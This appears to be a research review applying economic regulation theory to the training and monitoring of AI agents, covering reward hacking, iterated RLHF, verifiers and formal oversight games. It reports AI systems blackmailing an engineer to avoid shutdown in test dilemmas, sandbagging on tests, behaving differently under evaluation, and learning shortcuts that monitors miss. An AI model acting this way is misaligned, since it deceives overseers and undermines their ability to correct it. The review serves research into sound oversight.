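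*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that knowing costs would not solve. It studies auctions, where the bidders are buyers and low bids hurt the seller. If two bidders each bid a random amount between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3 when they bid independently and 1/2 when they always bid the same. Each bidder's own record looks the same in both cases. A regret test may not help either, because honest bids with some random variation already show regret, and correlation didn't increase it in the paper's simulations. The paper does not prove that this holds in general.

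Bidders that use the same language model may make correlated bids without intending to. Xu and colleagues tested 20 models in a simulated auction and found that the unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of 0.053 between two copies of one model with different prompts, and almost zero between different models. A correlation that small would be hard to police, because honest bidders in real auctions on the Ethereum blockchain were already so correlated that a regulator could act only on correlations above at least 0.50. The researchers suggest that regulators instead count how many independent decision-makers a market has.

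Some lawmakers prefer to restrict the programs or the information that passes between them. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that recent laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Senate conflict with the kind of learning that leads to competitive prices. In a simplified version of their proof, a learner has three actions. The first earns 0.5 in each of the first 500 rounds and −1 in each of the next 500. The second earns −1 and then 1 per round over the same periods, and the third always earns 0. No single action earns more than 0 over the whole game, but a learner with no swap regret must earn at least 250. It can do so only by responding to the change in payoffs, so its choices come to contain valuable information about the other side.

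Hartline and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen between two learning programs. A law against all such implicit exchange of information would therefore also ban programs that compete well. Their proof uses specially constructed games, which they concede may not represent real markets. They would rather give legal protection to programs that pass a data test and look more closely at software suppliers that pool competitors' data.

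### Who may plan ahead

The tax planner changes what the workers earn and lets them learn however they like, including how to avoid tax, so it needs a good model of how they will respond. The pricing regulator leaves the sellers' incentives alone and restricts how they may learn. It doesn't have to predict prices, but it needs to know roughly what the sellers' costs are.

The pricing regulator also prohibits sellers from anticipating responses in the way the planner depends on. The planner chooses taxes by considering how workers will respond to them, as a rule-maker with low Stackelberg regret does. Hartline, Long and Zhang consider this ability a problem in a seller, because a program that takes account of how its rivals would respond to a different strategy may learn that undercutting starts a price war, and so keep its prices high. In his 2026 note, Hartline writes that optimising over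 the whole repeated game is exactly the behaviour regulators need to curb.

This standard can also catch sellers who don't plan. A small shop that always adds the same mark-up to its costs could fail the test without colluding with anyone. Hartline, Wang and Zhang think this is acceptable, because good pricing programs are easy to get and a business has little reason to use a bad one. A tax planner doesn't need to forbid such habits and can set its rates to suit them, as long as its simulated workers share them.

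## Do these results apply to AI overseers of AI agents?

AI developers already use scoring models to rate an agent's outputs during training, and after release another model may check the agent's actions before they take effect. The overseer is the regulator and the agent is the regulated party, but how well the earlier results apply depends on how the agent adapts.

An agent in training adapts because the developer changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the score the overseer gives it. A deployed agent's weights usually stay fixed, but it can still adapt if it keeps notes from earlier tasks or if past approvals and refusals remain in its context, the text it works from. Users can also cause adaptation even when no agent learns. If they drop the agents that the overseer keeps blocking, the remaining agents will be those that get through, whether because they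 behave well or because the overseer misses their bad behaviour.

| | Agent in training | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | a model or program that scores outputs | a monitor or reviewer that approves or blocks actions |
| Response | new weights | new notes, a longer context, or replacement by another agent |
| Cost of gaming | a penalty the developer sets | failed tasks, extra work, the risk of being replaced |
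| Update speed | often thousands of agent updates per change of rule | notes can change after every task; users may take weeks to switch |

Nearly all the evidence comes from training. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to providing evidence about deployed agents. Its leader first learns how language-model agents respond to incentive signals, then chooses the signals that work best against that learned response. This resembles Miller and colleagues' two-stage method and has a similar weakness. The leader learns the response from records of experts or simple rules, so it can't anticipate a trick that isn't in the records.

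### Reward models as rule-makers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The developer then trains the agent to produce answers that score well. Because the reward model is trained on only a limited number of comparisons, it scores some answers too highly, and the agent tends to learn to produce those answers. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

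Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it early on. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimised an agent against a small model, the true score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. They measured how far the agent had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, and a and b as constants, the true gain from picking the best-scoring of many answers was

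d(a − bd).

The gain peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger agent gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

How far an agent can safely move depends on how much its reward model has learned. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the true gain grows at most like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M. If a prompt has 1,000 relevant comparisons, K should be about 7. With a million, K should be about 14, and the achievable gain is only about 40% higher. The formula closely fitted the paper's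 experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and again used a large model in place of people.

Unlike a lender, the developer can choose how heavily to penalize gaming. Training usually subtracts a penalty from the agent's score, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the agent and the model it started from. Suppose the amount of flattery in that model's answers is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model mistakenly gives flattery a weight of θ. The agent that does best under the penalty raises its average flattery by θ/λ, and the penalty subtracts λ/2 times the square of that increase from its score. The score example has the same formulas, and retraining there settled whenever λ was above 0.5.

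Raising λ might therefore prevent cycles, but it would also more heavily penalize changes that make answers better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not raise the true score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Retraining the reward model each round

Many developers collect new comparisons on the agent's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them, which is the kind of repeated retraining described in earlier sections. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process. In each round, the current agent answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter model, standing in for people, chose the better answer to each prompt. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward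 model on these choices and trained a 410-million-parameter agent against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

The reward model's scores moved closer to the true ones with each round. In the first round, the agent's true score dropped sharply below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even past that point if the agent restarted from its original version each round. Gains shrank after the third round, which suggests the process was settling, but four rounds are too few to confirm it. Some over-optimisation remained in every version.

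Two choices mattered most.

- **Which comparisons to use.** Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no substitute at first, although with reward models of 160 million parameters some ways of combining them came close.
- **Where the agent starts.** Restarting it from the original version each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the last agent, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

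Restarting also brings the process closer to Perdomo and colleagues' theory, in which people's data depend only on the current rule. An agent that continues from its previous version carries the effects of earlier reward models, as in the setting Brown and colleagues studied.

Updating both sides more often can be unstable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that alternates between updating the reward model and the agent, and reports that earlier methods of this kind would improve for a while and then "tank". Lowering the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, could prevent this but reduced performance. A small change to the agent's update rule prevented the collapse without that loss.

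### An agent that anticipates retraining

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) attributes the problem to the agent's short-sightedness. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the agent's outputs will become training data for the next reward model. The agent shifts towards outputs that the current reward model overrates. Retraining may correct that error, but by then the agent is exploiting another.

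An agent that anticipated the correction would have less to gain from exploiting errors. Suppose the developer fits the reward model by least squares, with a constant term, to the true values of the agent's outputs. The errors then average zero, so the average score after refitting equals the average true value. An agent that maximised its score after refitting would therefore also maximise true value. Zrnic and colleagues found a similar benefit when regulated parties led.

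Gauthier and colleagues prove that a far-sighted agent would in effect maximise its current score plus a term for how its outputs will change the next reward model. They approximate that term for a single output as

−(score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to retraining)².

Adding it during training lowers the reward for overrated outputs, especially where retraining would change the score most. Developers don't know the true value, so the researchers also tried estimating the error from how scores changed between the reward model's last two versions.

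They tested both versions on a language model with a billion parameters over 500 rounds, with another model supplying the preferences. A third model then compared answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version that used the true preferences beat ordinary retraining 63% of the time. The version that estimated the error won 55% of the time (242 answers to 201, with 374 ties). Only the first result is strong, and it relies on the true preferences, which a developer would not have.

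Much simpler remedies also worked in a smaller simulation. Ordinary retraining went wrong with a small reward model, but using a larger one or keeping all past data mostly fixed the problem. Keeping the latest 500 examples instead of one did not reliably help. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' result on pooling, so a developer might try more data and a larger reward model before a more complicated training rule.

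### Training the checker alongside the agent

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks each answer right or wrong. The verifier's accuracy then limits how long training remains useful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language-model verifiers that checked answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria. The weaker verifier agreed with a panel of reference models 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. The agent trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and then got worse by the panel's standard, while the agent trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended. In the medical trials with the weaker verifier, the rate of undeserved credit rose by about 25 percentage points over training for agents with 7, 14 and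 32 billion parameters.

Some researchers therefore train the verifier as the agent changes. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a generator and a verifier learned together without an outside answer key. The verifier learned from the difference between majority and minority answers, and over 90% of the rewards remained correct. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead used a second language model to look for new tricks in the agent's outputs and write a penalty for each. A judge then applied these penalties in later updates.

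In joint training, both sides may also raise their rewards without doing anything useful. *$V_1$* (2026) describes an "empty solution loop", in which the generator produces empty answers and the verifier earns a high reward for the easy task of marking them wrong. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), warns that an agent and its evaluator may settle on reward hacking that is merely harder to see. Retraining would not change such an outcome, so a developer also needs a measure that neither side trains on.

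### Training on the test

A developer that trains an agent on its own safety test can lose the test as an independent measure of the agent's behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had found in tests built on fictional dilemmas that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wrote similar scenarios and trained a model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action. The model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

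This training improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so the developer had, in effect, accidentally gamed its own test. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect.

Training on conversations in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the model gave advice worked better. It matched the improvement on the test with 1/28 of the data, and it also improved results on an older version of the audit. A developer can therefore try to change what the agent is disposed to do. A rule-maker that must judge people by a published score can change what they gain from an action, but it has no comparable way to change their dispositions.

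### Three formal models of oversight

An overseer with limited time can't examine every action of a deployed agent. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models how the two might divide the work. At each step, an agent with fixed habits proposes an action and either goes ahead ("play") or defers ("ask"), while a human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees.

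The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the agent can't gain by acting alone at the human's expense. It assumes a Markov potential game, in which each side's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part that its own behaviour can't affect.

1. Suppose the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking in some situation. Its private part is the same either way, so the shared part has not fallen.
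2. The human's value contains the same shared part, plus a private part that depends on the agent's behaviour.
3. By assumption, that private part doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. The human is therefore no worse off.

The assumption in the last step excludes humans who benefit simply from being asked. The simplest way to meet all the conditions is to give both sides the same reward, but this makes the theorem almost trivial, because anything that helps one side then helps the other by definition. The hard part is giving the agent that reward.

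If each side's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by playing, where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 20. If the shared reward lies between 0 and 1 per step, its discounted total is at most 100, so even with this small difference in aims, the human could lose a fifth of the maximum total reward.

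Two further theorems cover the case where both sides share a reward that penalises unsafe actions, questions and oversight. If at least one pair of strategies is always safe, then one of the safe pairs needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight by changing only its own strategy while staying safe. If each correction lowers later performance on the task by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

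Overman and Bayati tested the game on 144 scenarios in which an assistant used tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model separately learned the roles of agent and human. By the end, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% and 2.7%. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate when they share a reward. But the researchers had written the risks into the scenarios, so the reward already reflected which steps were dangerous, and no person took part.

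In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), each side knows something the other doesn't. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors detect whether the shelf will collapse. The operator knows how much she values speed and safety. On average, the grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks the chance of a collapse is 30%, so she expects to gain 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot grabs the item even when its sensors show that the shelf will collapse.

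The robot could prevent this if the operator treated every question as a warning, and it would then ask only when the shelf was unsafe. Even if the robot estimates only a 50% chance that she cares enough about accidents to stop it, the average gain is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. The robot has no reason to ask until the operator has committed to treating questions this way.

Over repeated rounds, the human may also learn from what happens. Her estimate of the danger has to pass only 34% before she starts to oversee. If the grab goes normally but leaves the shelf unsteady, which is twice as likely when the grab is unsafe, her estimate rises to 46%. Tong's model assumes that the robot shares the human's aims, so it doesn't cover a robot that would hide the problem.

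*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of shared aims. It treats oversight as a security game in which the defender commits to a probability of checking each target. Kim and colleagues suggest using it to audit training feedback, divide reviewers among fields such as coding and medicine, and decide which model should handle which task. The attacker may be a person who supplies bad feedback, or the worst thing that could go wrong. To find the best probabilities, the defender has to know how much harm a failure at each target would do, which Kim and colleagues list as an open problem. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and Tong's analysis is also purely theoretical.

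### Convergence

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem requires a strongly convex loss and a response that changes smoothly with the rule. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature of a small reward model's loss at 81 points in training, and at every point the loss curved downwards in some direction. Wolf and colleagues add that the response is generally not smooth, because a small change in the reward model can lead training to a very different agent.

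The KL divergence penalty makes the response smoother in principle. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that a fully trained agent gives each answer its original probability times e^(score/λ), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. If retraining changes every score by at most δ, no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2δ/λ). With λ = 1 and δ = 0.001, the change is at most 0.2%. But Wolf and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, and with the same δ this allows a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

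Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures of rules requires only a learner with low regret, not a smooth response. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a similar loop for RLHF. The developer fits the reward model to all the human data collected so far, trains an agent to exploit it as much as possible, collects new data and repeats. The experiments on pooling make this approach promising, but low regret is hard to guarantee for a large neural network.

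### Order of play

Researchers disagree about who leads in RLHF. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the designer of the reward model the leader and the agent the follower. Gauthier and colleagues reverse the roles, as does some of the work covered in the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026). Both can be right, because the side that updates less often leads. Wolf and colleagues' agent took 6,000 steps for each new reward model, which made the reward model the leader. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model experiment, the two sides updated equally often, so neither clearly led.

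The developer gains little from leading if it only fits the reward model to past comparisons. To benefit, it would have to choose the reward model that produces the best agent after training. It could do this by training an agent on each candidate and comparing the results. This is expensive for large models, but the developer can do it privately before anyone uses the agent, whereas a lender has to try its rules on real borrowers. The comparison is useful only if the agents behave the same way when people use them, and Kim and colleagues note that models sometimes behave differently when being evaluated.

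For deployed agents, whether the overseer leads or follows depends on how the adaptation happens. An overseer that its owner revises once a month leads an agent that updates its notes after every task, but it may follow a user population that takes a year to switch products.

### Patience and exploitable learning

Ordinary training rewards an agent for its score under the current reward model, not for its effect on the next one. This makes the agent myopic about the rule, so the ratchet effect has no obvious source in training. It could arise if the agent had acquired goals that extended beyond the current round and understood how the developer would use its results. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests.

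A deployed agent that keeps notes has a more direct way to plan. Delay, the remedy Haghtalab and colleagues propose, may work well here if the overseer's owner controls the notes. Suppose the owner erases them after every 50 tasks, and the overseer changes its rule only after the notes are gone. An agent that cares only about those 50 tasks then gains nothing by misleading the overseer. But delay fails if the agent's aims are in its weights and extend to later copies of itself. Nobody can determine a model's discount factor by inspecting the model, so it would be unwise to rely on an assumed value.

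An overseer should also be careful about learning from past totals when it faces an agent that plans, because the agent can exploit this. Pooling all past data worked best in the training experiments, but the agents in them did not plan. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) already uses Exp3, a method that can be exploited in this way, to train a leader that sets tasks for other models. Those models have no long-term plan, so the danger there is theoretical.

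Methods with low swap regret would be more practical for an AI overseer than for a human inspector, because the AI would make far more decisions. An overseer that judged 100,000 actions a day would need only 55 days to reach the guarantee that took 15,000 years of daily decisions in an earlier example. But it would still need to learn how well each of its possible decisions would have turned out, and when it blocks an action, it never sees what the action would have done.

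### Random checks

The case for random checks is that the overseer can't check everything, and this is still true when it oversees AI agents. Agents in training probably fit the theory better than fish vendors or drivers do, because they experience the true odds of being checked over many thousands of attempts, while a vendor has to guess them from a few visits.

Agents can also learn to hide, as the vendors did. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 to an agent, the penalty for a detected shortcut is 20, and the developer checks 10% of outputs. If every check finds the shortcut, its expected penalty is 2, and training removes it. If the agent finds a version that 60% of checks miss, the expected penalty falls to 0.8, and training rewards the hidden version. Checking 15% of outputs would fix this example by raising the expected penalty to 1.2, but more checks can't help against a version that no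 check recognises.

### Costs, goals and copies

Most of the theory assumes that gaming costs stay the same from round to round. A developer can keep λ fixed during training, but a deployed agent's costs change whenever it gets a new tool or a more capable model replaces it. Larger agents did not exploit their overseers much more than smaller ones did in Gao and colleagues' experiments or in the rubric study, but neither compared successive generations of deployed agents.

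The theory also assumes that the regulated party's goals stay fixed. Training changes an agent's goals as well as its behaviour, and the result depends on the agent's earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical final training could still adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. A developer therefore can't assume that two agents with the same final training will respond to a rule in the same way.

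The agents are also not independent. Thousands of copies of one model share the same weights, so a trick that training reinforces on one task can spread to other tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* found that sharing weights linked reward hacking across prompts, and that the link disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the weights. A lender with many applicants is partly protected because each applicant hardly affects the score, but a single model may produce all the data its overseer learns from. The copies resemble the fully organised population described in an earlier section, except that ordinary training doesn't teach them to use their joint influence.

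### Overseers that can't judge the outcome

Retraining helps only if somebody can tell good outputs from bad ones. In the experiments by Gao, Wolf, Aouad, Gauthier and their colleagues, the labels came from a model that defined the truth, so they never contained a consistent mistake. Real labels might contain one, and an agent that correctly anticipated retraining on them would then learn to produce whatever the labellers wrongly approve of.

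Exact checks can solve this where the rules are clear enough to write as code. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained agents against seven flawed verifiers, one of which applied an outdated policy, and also scored every output with an exact verifier to measure the gap between the flawed and exact scores at each step of training. Where running exact checks on everything is impractical, checking a sample may be enough. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's verified reward rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend. Such audits serve the same purpose as the mystery shoppers in Chile. Neither exact checks nor audits help with work that nobody can yet check.

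An overseer built from the same model as the agent may share its mistakes. When Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model similar to Claude to select training examples, they got even worse results than the 15% from a language-model judge. They think the preference model was itself uncertain about what good behaviour looked like in those dilemmas. But in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), a frozen monitor built from an earlier version of the agent's model kept reward hacking low through 720 training steps on coding tasks, and the share of honest solutions rose. This monitor probably did better because it could already recognise cheating on a coding test, whereas the preference model couldn't judge the dilemmas soundly.
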